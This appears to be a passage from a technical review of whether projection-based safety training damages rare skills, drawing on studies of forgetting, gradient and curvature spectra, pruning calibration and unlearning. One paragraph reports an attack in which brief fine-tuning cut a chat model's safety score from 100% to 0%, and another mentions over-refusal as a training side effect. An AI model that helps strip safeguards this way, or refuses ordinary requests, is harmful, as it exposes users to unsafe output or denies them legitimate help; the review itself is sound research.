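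Writing tests showed more damage than multiple-choice questions did. Krasnodębska and colleagues asked each model to rephrase text, give opinions and write polite requests, using 50 prompts per language. Another model graded the results. In the 8B model, fluency and correctness fell more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In the 70B model, fluency mostly improved but correctness fell, again most in low-resource languages. English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the language of the question. For German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40%. Those questions were harmful requests and the replies were mostly refusals, so the drop may not extend to ordinary conversation.

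Other kinds of fine-tuning can do much more harm to an omitted language. In *CroCo* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of EuroLLM-9B on translated data in several languages lowered its scores on all 11 tests in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, languages the data did not include. The largest fall was 12.1 points, on a Norwegian commonsense test. Preference training on pairs of the model's own answers did much less harm. For another model, aya-3B, scores in the trained languages stayed at or above their starting level in 12 of 14 settings. Thede and colleagues likewise found that DPO on legal and medical data did less damage than instruction tuning and could recover part of what instruction tuning had lost.

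However, preference training can sharply reduce some abilities. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 mini could still recognise different perspectives and adopt them on request. Both abilities stayed above 80% under weak DPO pressure towards the preferred view but fell below 25% under strong pressure.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) tested methods that encourage a model to represent different languages in the same way. These methods improved translation between languages that appeared in the fine-tuning data but not as a pair. When the target language was missing from the data, quality still fell by more than ten points on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality. In terms of projection, a new pair may lie largely within the span of directions that the data already uses, while writing in a missing language probably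 needs directions outside that span.

### A few patterns explain much of the damage

If different kinds of training tend to damage the same examples, a developer could measure a few losses and predict the rest. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested this idea. They fine-tuned a model separately on each of up to 142 tasks. After each run, they measured how much the loss had risen on a large sample of the model's original training data. The results form a matrix Z with one row per task and one column per example. They then approximated it by a sum of a few simple patterns:

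Z ≈ α₁β₁ᵀ + α₂β₂ᵀ + … + α_rβ_rᵀ.

With a single pattern (r = 1), each task has one destructiveness score, each example has one fragility score, and the predicted damage is their product. If example A has fragility 0.1, example B has fragility 0.3, and a new task raises the loss on A by 0.15, then the task's destructiveness is 1.5 and the predicted rise on B is 0.45. One probe is therefore enough to predict the damage to every other example. With r patterns, at least r probes are necessary, and more if the measurements are noisy.

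Across 85 tasks and about 140,000 documents, one pattern explained more than half of the variation in forgetting for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three patterns explained at least 69%. The fit was worse for newer and more capable models. On 19 tasks, three patterns explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% for OLMo2.

Jin and Ren then predicted the effects of new tasks from 30 randomly chosen probe examples. In one test, they predicted which questions OLMo-7B-Instruct would change from right to wrong. The best method had an F1 score of 58, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted losses that occurred with the share of actual losses that were predicted. For new tasks unlike the earlier ones, the best score was 44.

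An even simpler model, which adds one number for the task to one number for the example, scored almost as well, with 56 and 44. These methods therefore mostly predict which examples are fragile whatever the model learns. They are much less able to predict losses specific to one kind of training. Damage that only safety training does to a rare skill would be one such loss, and it could account for so little of the total variation that leaving it out would barely lower the fit.

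The probes also depend on previous fine-tuning runs. Thirty examples can predict the damage to 140,000 others only because those runs showed how fragile each of the others is. The probes cannot predict damage to a skill that no column of the matrix represents.

Low-rank forgetting would still be encouraging for projection. The matrix's rank depends on how varied both the updates and the examples are. If most training changes a model in a few similar directions, the damage follows a few patterns even when the examples' gradients point in thousands of directions, and a reference set would have to cover only those few harmful directions. But Jin and Ren's tasks were ordinary instruction data, such as question answering and summarisation, and safety training might add another pattern of damage.

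Results on OLMo-1B cast doubt on the first-order argument behind projection. The first-order estimate of forgetting, which is the inner product of an example's gradient with the change in the weights, had a correlation of −0.003 with actual forgetting. The inner product between the gradients of the new task and the old example had a correlation of 0.061 with forgetting, and text similarity did no better. First-order estimates evidently predict the outcome of a whole training run poorly, possibly because of curvature. Residuals measured only once, before safety training, may be equally poor predictors, which is another reason to refresh the gradients during training.

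### Lost knowledge and lost access

A wrong answer after training does not prove the model has lost the knowledge behind it. Harmon and colleagues found that some models that had learned to program then gave their answers inside Python code, or replied with a number where the test required a letter. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained models to reason in Greek, one training recipe raised the share of replies without the required answer line from 12% to between 33% and 40%. All 12 fine-tuned models also scored about three points lower on common sense, but this apparent forgetting depended on how the test elicited the answers.

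An experimenter can test whether knowledge survives later training by briefly retraining the model on some of the old material and testing it on the rest. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Retraining could not have taught the model the answers in the test half, so it must have retained that knowledge, with only about 4% lost by the end of training.

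The same thing can happen to safety behaviour. Zheng and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a little fine-tuning reduced a chat model's safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%.

Other evidence of lost access comes from the wrong answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty facts one after another. When it then got every question about a fact wrong, 68.8% of those wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones, but this alone does not show that the older facts were still intact.

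Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so much knowledge can disappear from view at once. In their simplest model, each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question, and every key is the sum of a part common to all facts and a part of its own:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is the common direction, e_i is specific to fact i, and α measures how much the keys share. A gradient step on a new fact changes the model's internal state for an old fact in proportion to the overlap of their keys. The specific parts of two keys are nearly orthogonal, so the overlap is about α for every pair. If the new facts all have answers of a similar kind, their updates add up, and the states of all the old facts move together towards those answers.

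Such a shift hides old facts without erasing them. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, the other old answers score at most 3, and the new answers score 4. A shift that adds 2 to every new answer raises them to 6, so the model chooses one of them. The correct answer still ranks first among the old ones, and subtracting the shift makes the model choose it again.

Palit and colleagues confirmed this in a real language model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned it on new facts until it failed on many old ones, then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Small changes specific to each fact also caused a slower loss, which remained after the removal and was real erasure.

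The two kinds of loss place very different demands on a reference set. In Palit and colleagues' simple model, suppose the developer protects the keys of n reference facts, as NSPO protects layer inputs. If the specific parts are exactly orthogonal, the share of the common shift that this blocks, even for facts outside the reference set, is

nα / (nα + 1 − α).

With α = 0.5, 20 reference facts block 95% of the common shift. With α = 0.1, 20 facts block 69% and 200 block 96%. Adding more reference facts does not protect the specific part of a fact outside the set, because that part is orthogonal to all of them. A few hundred examples could therefore prevent a collapse that affects everything at once, but not the gradual erasure of individual facts they omit.

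Safety training seems likely to cause a common shift, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words, making the new answers even more alike than those in these experiments. Over-refusal of this kind is one possible reason why mathematics problems alone protected factual recall in OGPSA. The shift might also be harder to reverse in safety training, because harmful requests have a great deal in common. When the new facts were arbitrary, OLMo 2 recovered many old facts as it continued to train on the new ones, because the shift stopped being useful once the model had learned each new fact separately. When the new facts shared something that helped to predict their answers, the shift stayed useful and the model never recovered the old facts.

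### What safety training has not yet been tested for

Of these studies, only Krasnodębska and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and then measured general ability, and they report averages. Thede and colleagues, *CroCo* and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used preference training for other purposes. The evidence on individual questions, fact frequency, low-rank patterns and recovery of knowledge comes from instruction tuning, reasoning training or teaching models new facts. No published study appears to count the individual facts that a model loses in safety training and sort them by rarity.

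Much of that count could be done without new training. Developers who have compared safety training with and without projection could publish their models' answers to each question, and a second run of the original model to show how many answers change by chance. Sorting the lost questions by frequency, language and subject would show whether rare ones are more likely to be lost. Briefly retraining the model on ordinary questions and then testing it on the lost ones would help distinguish answers that safety training erased from those it only suppressed.

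## Whether rare skills lie in directions a small reference set misses

A small reference set can protect abilities it does not sample if a model's abilities share a few strong directions. Sun and colleagues rely on this premise for OGPSA, citing evidence that fine-tuning often takes place in low-dimensional subspaces. Measurements on language models support the premise better for activations than for gradients or curvature.

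### Activation, gradient and curvature spectra

A spectrum is the list of a matrix's eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Three spectra matter for reference sets:

- The activation spectrum comes from the average of xxᵀ, where x is a layer's input. A large eigenvalue means that inputs often have a large component in that direction.
- The gradient spectrum comes from the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on one example. A large eigenvalue means that changing the weights in that direction changes the loss on many examples, or changes it greatly on a few.
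- The curvature spectrum comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A large eigenvalue means that the average loss bends sharply in that direction.

Low-rank activations do not imply low-rank gradients. Each token contributes δxᵀ to a linear layer's gradient, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If every x pointed in the same direction but the δ vectors spanned 1,000 dimensions, the activations would have rank 1, while the per-token gradients, flattened into vectors, would have rank 1,000.

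A gradient can also point away from the direction of highest curvature. The loss ½(100a² + b²) has curvature 100 along a and 1 along b everywhere. At a = 0, b = 1, the gradient is (0, 1), which lies entirely along b. At a = 0.1, b = 1, it is (10, 1), which lies almost entirely along a. Changing a by only 0.1 turns the gradient by 84 degrees, even though the curvature stays the same.

If the answers are random samples from the model's own predicted probabilities, the average of ggᵀ exactly equals the expected curvature, which statisticians call the Fisher information. But the average gradient g is zero, because the gradients of different answers cancel. If a developer filled OGPSA's reference set with such samples, its averaged gradients would contain only noise at the start of training, however sharp the curvature.

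### Activations on mathematics text

Fang and colleagues measured activation spectra in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while it solved competition mathematics problems. The eigenvalues fell by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The table gives the share of input directions that NB-LoRA's 99% rule leaves free. The up- and down-projections belong to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

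| Layer type | Input dimensions | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 30 | Average of six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2,048 | 67% | 37% | 20% | 19% | 34% |
| Up-projection | 2,048 | 51% | 28% | 13% | 12% | 29% |
| Down-projection | 11,008 | 64% | 50% | 15% | 54% | 45% |

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning activations occupy a low-dimensional subspace fairly describes where most of the energy lies. But in the up-projection of layer 30, covering 99% of the energy takes 88% of the input directions, even for mathematics alone.

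This helps protect unseen capabilities but leaves less room for new training. If the inputs of a rare skill pointed in random directions, about 88% of their squared length would fall inside the protected subspace in that up-projection, and the exposed component outside it would have 35% of their length. In the model's first attention layer, the exposed component would have 82% of their length. Real inputs are probably better protected than random ones, because all text shares some features. But the features that distinguish a rare skill from mathematics may lie mostly in unprotected directions, especially in early layers, whose inputs still depend heavily on individual words.

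These spectra come from mathematics text alone, so they do not show how much other skills use the free directions. A developer could find out by running Basque text or software commands through the model and measuring what share of their energy lies in those directions.

### A few strong gradient directions and a long tail

The premise has less support from gradients. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) studied GaLore, an optimizer that saves memory by keeping only the strongest directions of each weight matrix's gradient. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, at most about 20 directions held half of the gradient's squared norm. The remaining singular values declined smoothly, with no visible cutoff. At the 128th direction, the singular value was only about 0.5% larger than the next.

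Thomas then split one batch of text in half and computed the 128 strongest directions from each half. The two sets were 0.73 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal), almost as far apart as sets computed at different times in training (0.74). Only about 39 of the 128 directions appeared in both halves. The number was about 50 in a model with 70 million parameters and 21 in one with 6.9 billion. The directions from the two halves also differed greatly in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B.

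The unstable directions still contain real information. If the tail were only sampling noise, averaging 64 times as many gradients would shrink it to an eighth of its size. Thomas found that it shrank only to between a quarter and two fifths. Shuffling the documents to break up correlations within each one removed only a small part of this effect. The tail therefore consists largely of many weak but real directions, and none of the averaging that Thomas tried separated the top 128 from the rest.

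Many rare skills, each contributing a little to the gradient, would produce such a tail. But Thomas did not link the tail to particular skills, and it could have other causes. The tail's singular values follow a power law with an exponent between 1.03 and 1.35, a range that includes both exponents Michaud and colleagues found for skill frequencies. This similarity is weak evidence that rare skills cause the tail, because singular values are not frequencies.

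The instability does little harm to GaLore, because almost any choice of tail directions captures a similar share of the gradient. It matters more for a protected subspace, because the choice determines which directions are protected. A method that stored the top 128 directions from a reference batch would protect a similar share of the average gradient whichever examples it drew, but the weak directions it included would depend largely on chance. OGPSA has no such cut-off, but its averaging still leaves rare directions unprotected.

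### What a low intrinsic dimension implies

Sun and colleagues cite work on intrinsic dimension as part of their evidence. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions in the smallest random subspace to which training can be confined while the model still reaches 90% of its usual performance. In 2021, Armen Aghajanyan, Sonal Gupta and Luke Zettlemoyer used the low intrinsic dimension of language models to explain why fine-tuning works so well, but their experiments covered only classification tasks.

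*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) tested whether the result also holds for text generation. Earlier work on text generation had stopped at 500,000 dimensions because of memory limits. Schioppa used more efficient random projections and doubled the dimension during training whenever progress stalled.

| Task | Measure of performance | Intrinsic dimension |
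|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RoBERTa) | Accuracy | 8,192 |
| Summarising news articles (BART) | Overlap of single words | 17 to 34 million |
| Summarising news articles (BART) | Overlap of word pairs | About 134 million, the whole model |

Most abilities a developer wants to protect involve writing text, so the classification result is a poor guide to them. The summarisation result comes from only one task on one model, but it is enough to refute the idea that fine-tuning always has a low intrinsic dimension.

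Even a low intrinsic dimension would not directly support using a small reference set. It means that a model can learn a task in a random subspace of that size, because a large model has many different solutions available, but the task's gradient need not lie in that subspace. In a model with seven billion parameters, a random subspace of 8,192 dimensions contains about one millionth of the squared length of any given vector, so protecting it would protect almost nothing. Low intrinsic dimension does suggest that safety training can succeed with many directions blocked.

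### Curvature and rarely used knowledge

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the parts of OLMo-2 7B's weights where the average loss was flattest and tested which abilities remained. They estimated curvature with a method called K-FAC.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the average of xxᵀ over the inputs and the average of δδᵀ over the output gradients.
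2. Compute the eigenvectors of both averages. Each pair of an input and an output eigenvector defines one component of the weight matrix, and the product of the two eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The model kept the following shares of its original scores.

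| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Across 26 kinds of fact, accuracy fell more on the rarer ones. It changed by no more than a few points on the most common, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, which are among the rarest. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

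Memorized facts lie in directions that look flat because averaging over many examples dilutes each fact's curvature, even though the loss on an individual memorized example is usually very sharp. Suppose that each of 1,000 facts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and none in the others' directions, and that all 1,000 examples also share a mechanism with a curvature of 1. In the average, each fact's direction has a curvature of only 0.1, a tenth of the shared mechanism's. A developer who protected the directions of highest average curvature would choose the mechanism and leave every fact unprotected.

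This is the clearest evidence that some abilities depend on directions that look unimportant in an average over general text, but it does not establish that safety training damages those abilities. Merullo and colleagues deleted components, which also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) from 19.0 to 22.8. Safety training makes smaller changes and may barely affect these components. The researchers also chose the layers that worked best for suppressing memorized text, so other layers may show a weaker pattern.

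Flat directions also support skills that are not rare, such as arithmetic. In one example, the edited model set up a word problem exactly as it had before the edit, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorized such sums or computes them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses for other text. Either way, the directions used for arithmetic are weak in an average over general text but would be strong in a reference set of mathematics problems. A developer can therefore strengthen the protection of a known ability by including more examples of it in the reference set.

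The result is also relevant to why OGPSA protected factual recall in one model when its reference data was school mathematics. Arithmetic and factual recall both depend on low-curvature components, but nothing suggests that they depend on the same ones. If individual facts have their own directions, 200 word problems are unlikely to cover them. It is therefore more plausible that the problems prevented a general shift, such as a tendency to refuse, than that they protected each fact separately.

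### Learning outside the dominant directions

Another group of experiments tests whether training makes progress in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. The dominant subspace contains the few sharpest directions, often one per class in a classification task, and the bulk contains all the others. When small classifiers train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch, almost the whole gradient soon lies in the dominant subspace.

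*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the training loss of small networks stopped falling when updates were restricted to the dominant subspace, the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Updates restricted to the remaining directions, called the bulk, worked as well as ordinary SGD, although training often became unstable at larger learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the step size in the bulk markedly affected the speed of training, while changing it in the dominant subspace had little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division between the dominant subspace and the bulk when several copies of a network trained separately and periodically averaged their weights.

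The loss ½(100a² + b²) shows how this can happen. It is a valley, steep along a and nearly flat along b. Random variation between batches keeps pushing the parameters slightly up the sides, so most of each gradient points back across the valley. Those steps cancel out over time, and lasting progress comes from the small component along the floor. In small classifiers, the gradient leaves the dominant subspace when it is computed on all the data instead of on batches, as expected if batch noise is the cause.

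*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that a network confined to "the bulk" could not learn at all. This is compatible with the result above because the paper defines the bulk by how the final parameters depend on the initial ones, not by curvature. Its bulk consists of directions in which training hardly changes the parameters.

Language models may differ from small classifiers. When Schioppa fine-tuned three of them, the gradient's alignment with the sharpest directions was only 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART, so most of the gradient was already in the bulk, outside those directions.

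If safety training also learns mainly in the bulk, protecting a few dominant directions should do little to hinder it. But it would also give little protection, because the updates that change the model's behaviour could still alter any skill that depends on the bulk. Nobody has tested this for safety training. In the experiments above, the dominant subspace also comes from the curvature of the training loss, whereas a reference set would supply the curvature of other losses.

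### Measuring the overlap with safety gradients

Spectra can indicate whether a rare skill is exposed, but not whether safety training harms it, because harm in the first-order formula also requires a negative cosine between the skill's residual and the projected safety gradient. No study published by 2026 appears to report this cosine for rare skills.

The closest measurements concern common abilities and do not compare them with rare skills. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) compares safety gradients from harmful prompts with gradients from general benchmarks, separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). It defines conflict as (1 − cosine)/2, so 0 means the gradients point in the same direction and 1 means they point in opposite directions. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety training had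 a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

Such cosines can be misleadingly small. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found values of about 0.006 across all parameters even where significant correlations existed, so it compared only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most. This gives larger cosines, but the formula for harm uses the inner product over every parameter. A cosine of 0.006 is also not negligible, since two random vectors in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003.

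Sampling noise also shrinks a measured cosine. At a noise scale of 100, a true cosine of 0.5 between two mean gradients measures about 0.005 with one example on each side and 0.33 with 200. An extension of the two-batch method for measuring residuals can correct for this.

1. Choose rare skills that the model reliably has, such as a minor language or a set of obscure facts, along with some common skills for comparison. Keep all of them out of the reference set.
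2. Use two batches to estimate the length of each skill's residual, and do the same for the projected safety gradient.
3. Take the inner product of each residual with the projected safety gradient, and divide it by the two lengths to obtain the cosine.
4. Repeat at several points in training.

Using a single layer would take fewer computing resources, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this when it compared the gradients of 400 aligned and 400 misaligned examples. But Schioppa found that inner products from one layer of GPT-2 can be a poor substitute for those of the full model, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.90 depending on the layer. Random sketches of 8,192 numbers reached 0.98, but a cosine estimated from a sketch of that size is typically off by about 0.01, which is too much to detect a value of 0.006. For a few dozen skills, a developer could store the full gradients instead.

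Comparing whole subspaces also requires a control comparison between two batches of the same skill. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes how to compute the principal angles between the dominant directions of two gradients in the same layer. Thomas found that two halves of one batch disagree substantially, so large angles between a rare skill and safety training would mean little unless the control angles were much smaller.

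A developer who only wants to measure the harm to a rare skill can skip the skill gradients. They can take one small projected safety step, measure the loss on the same rare-skill examples before and after, and divide the change by the learning rate. This gives the combined effect of the two lengths and the cosine, but doesn't separate them. Repeating the test with larger steps would show where curvature starts to matter, which is important because Jin and Ren found almost no correlation between first-order estimates and actual forgetting over a whole training run.

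## Evidence from pruning, unlearning and knowledge editing

Engineers also use a small sample to decide what a model keeps when they prune it, remove knowledge from it or edit single facts. They have varied that sample across subjects and languages that no projection-based safety experiment has tested. Most of these methods use layer activations, so the results are more relevant to NSPO and NB-LoRA than to OGPSA, which uses averaged gradients.

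### How calibration data steer compression

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero, while quantization stores them all with fewer bits. Many methods do this without retraining. They run a small calibration set through the model, record each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and look for compressed weights Ŵ that change the layer's outputs on those inputs as little as possible. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, write the quantity to minimise as

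‖WX − ŴX‖².

If Δ is the change in the weights, this equals ‖ΔX‖², which depends on the calibration text only through XXᵀ. NSPO computes its protected directions from the same matrix. It blocks changes in directions that the reference text uses, whereas compression has to change the weights somewhere and puts most of the error in directions where the calibration text has little energy. Both methods can therefore damage a capability that depends on directions the sampled text barely uses.

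The pruning method Wanda simplifies the problem by scoring each weight separately. The score is the weight's size multiplied by the length of the corresponding row of X, which measures how strongly the calibration text activates that input. A weight of 2 whose input has length 0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has length 5 scores 0.5. Wanda therefore deletes the larger weight first, even if text in another language constantly activates its input. SparseGPT uses all of XXᵀ and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

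### The number of calibration examples

Williams and Aletras compressed nine language models with two pruning and two quantization methods. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five English sources, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per set. For LLaMA-7B, they also varied the number of sequences and measured perplexity (lower is better), which was 5.68 for the uncompressed model.

| Method | 1 sequence | 128 sequences |
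|---|---|---|
| SpQR (quantization) | about 5.74 | about 5.74 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 6.13 | 5.90 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 12.50 | 11.56 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 55.26 | 11.12 |

SparseGPT's poor result with one sequence fits the theory of covariance estimation. LLaMA-7B's attention layers take inputs with 4,096 dimensions, so one 2,048-token sequence leaves at least half the directions without any data. Wanda needs only the norm of each input coordinate, and a short text is enough to estimate that fairly well. SparseGPT was also the only method whose accuracy kept improving noticeably beyond 128 sequences, though quadrupling that number added only 0.4 points.

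With a later pruning method, *GPrune-LLM* (2026), average accuracy similarly showed no trend as the number of samples per dataset rose from 128 to 2,048, staying between 45.7% and 46.7%.

Samples of the same size can give very different results even when average results are flat. When Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, using ten calibration samples from one web corpus, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. For Vicuna-7B calibrated on news articles, it ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%, although perplexity barely differed between samples. None of the safety experiments that varied reference-set size reports results for repeated samples of the same size.

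Quantization depends much less on the calibration sample than pruning does. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) found that the best and worst calibration sources for Gemma 2B differed by 0.6 to 2.0 points under quantization and by 3.2 to 7.5 points under pruning. When another model, Phi-2, was quantized, calibrating on random words instead of web text lowered scores by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. Quantization does so little damage that it hardly matters which directions the calibration set protects.

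### Losses behind a stable average

Research on small image classifiers had already shown that compression can harm some classes more than others. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%, but for 637 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the effect at 90% pruning is real, but the 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are little more than noise.

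Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the long tail of infrequent cases. The images it affected most were also hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, and people judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images. The pruning method ranks weights by size and uses no calibration set, so the study does not show which sample would have prevented the losses.

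Later work on language models varied the sample and measured several abilities separately. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 128 calibration sequences each time. The table gives the percentage of its original scores that the pruned model kept. C4 is a corpus of web text, and the balanced set takes 32 sequences from each of four domains.

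| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

With web text alone, the model lost almost all its ability to program. A developer who checked only commonsense questions would have missed this, because scores on those questions hardly changed. Mathematics data preserved more coding ability than web text did, so protection carries over between domains to some extent, but a set combining mathematics and code preserved far more.

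The balanced set also allows a rough comparison of size with coverage. It has a quarter as many general sequences as the C4 set (96 fewer), yet general ability was only one point lower, and code ability was 52 points higher. Mathematics had only 32 sequences of its own, and its retention was 38% instead of 52%. The smaller sample may explain that drop, or too few weights may have survived to support all four domains.

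The balanced set also did better on benchmarks that share no task with the calibration data. When no suitable corpora are available, the developer can ask the unpruned model to write examples for each domain. On Qwen2.5-7B, sets built this way kept 75.8% of total ability after pruning with SparseGPT, compared with 74.0% for the balanced real data. A developer could fill gaps in a reference set the same way, if they know which abilities to ask for.

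### An English sample and other languages

The clearest example of a large but narrow sample failing involves Lithuanian. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) pruned four models that divide much of their network into blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The pruning method averages each expert's contribution over the calibration tokens that reach it and deletes the experts with the lowest averages. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and is deleted first.

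Each calibration set had 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, or about two million tokens in total. Removing a quarter of the experts lowered the scores of models calibrated on English by a median of 1.7 points on English reading comprehension and 21.4 points on the same test in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B still had 93.3% accuracy in English, but its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing.

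| Calibration language | Extra loss in Lithuanian compared with English |
|---|---|
| English | 23.5 points |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 points |
| Half of each | 5.6 points |

Replacing half the English text removed most of the gap. Lithuanian calibration never significantly harmed English comprehension, so calibration transfers much better from Lithuanian to English than the other way around. This is possibly because Lithuanian text also activates most of what the model uses for English, while English text doesn't activate something it uses for Lithuanian.

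The experts kept after English and Lithuanian calibration overlapped by 90% to 94%, so the damage came from a small difference. In the last layers, just eight experts receive 55% to 72% of the expert selections for Lithuanian, and English calibration removed some of them. Similarity scores between protected subspaces can also hide small but damaging differences.

English calibration samples work better for widely used languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that earlier studies of expert pruning largely found them sufficient for such languages, at least at moderate levels of pruning. Lithuanian, by contrast, makes up only 0.17% of a recent web archive.

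Adding languages to the calibration data does not help every language. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studied a method that removes whole blocks of layers. On a Llama model, calibrating on a balanced mixture of languages improved Hindi and Marathi but made Tamil much worse. A block is either removed or kept, so a better sample can still lead to a worse decision for one language. Gradient projection does not have this problem, because adding a protected direction leaves the others protected.

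### Retain sets in unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or the contents of a copyrighted book, from a trained model. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023) defines the forget set as the examples to remove and the retain set as the rest of the training data. In practice, developers use a much smaller retain set. Many methods include it in the loss, which discourages damage but does not rule it out.

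Unlearning, like safety training and unlike pruning, targets particular content, and the damage tends to fall near that target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's internal representations. It found that the nearest examples degraded most, so it samples them more often during training. *RA²* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can look intact on general benchmarks but become unstable when a harmless question mentions something close to the removed topic.

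*PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes an audit that would reveal this pattern by measuring losses separately on the forget set, held-out passages about similar subjects, and passages from distant domains. The same test would suit safety training, with the harmful requests in place of the forget set.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) used the inner products from the first-order argument to trace damage on the retain set to a different cause, requests to forget facts the model had never seen. Gradients for these requests overlapped far more with the retain set's gradient than gradients for memorized facts did, and they caused most of the damage. A memorized fact seems to have directions of its own, while trying to erase an absent fact changes parts of the model that many tasks share. Safety training may have a similar effect when it teaches a model to withhold information it never had.

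These results concern which examples to retain. They do not establish how many a developer needs.

### Nullify

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the unlearning method most similar to safety projection. The method leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's activations while the model processes a prompt. Its keep set, which serves as the reference set, combines the retain set with general prompts.

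1. Run the keep set through the model. At each of ten chosen layers, store the activation h at the last token of each prompt.
2. Find the directions in which these activations have the least energy, and build the projection P onto them. By default, P leaves 75% of directions free and protects the rest.
3. Compute r, the average difference between the activations when the prompt ends with the memorized answer and when it ends with "I don't know".
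4. Fit a matrix M that turns the projected activations of forget prompts into r. When a new prompt arrives, add a negative multiple of Mh to its activations, which moves the model towards "I don't know".

If h lies entirely in the protected directions, then Ph = 0 and the correction is zero. By the formula for M, every correction points along r, and its strength is a weighted sum of inner products between Ph and the projected activations of the forget prompts. A prompt outside the keep set therefore gets no correction if its Ph is orthogonal to those projected activations, even if Ph is large. The first-order formula for safety projection has the same structure.

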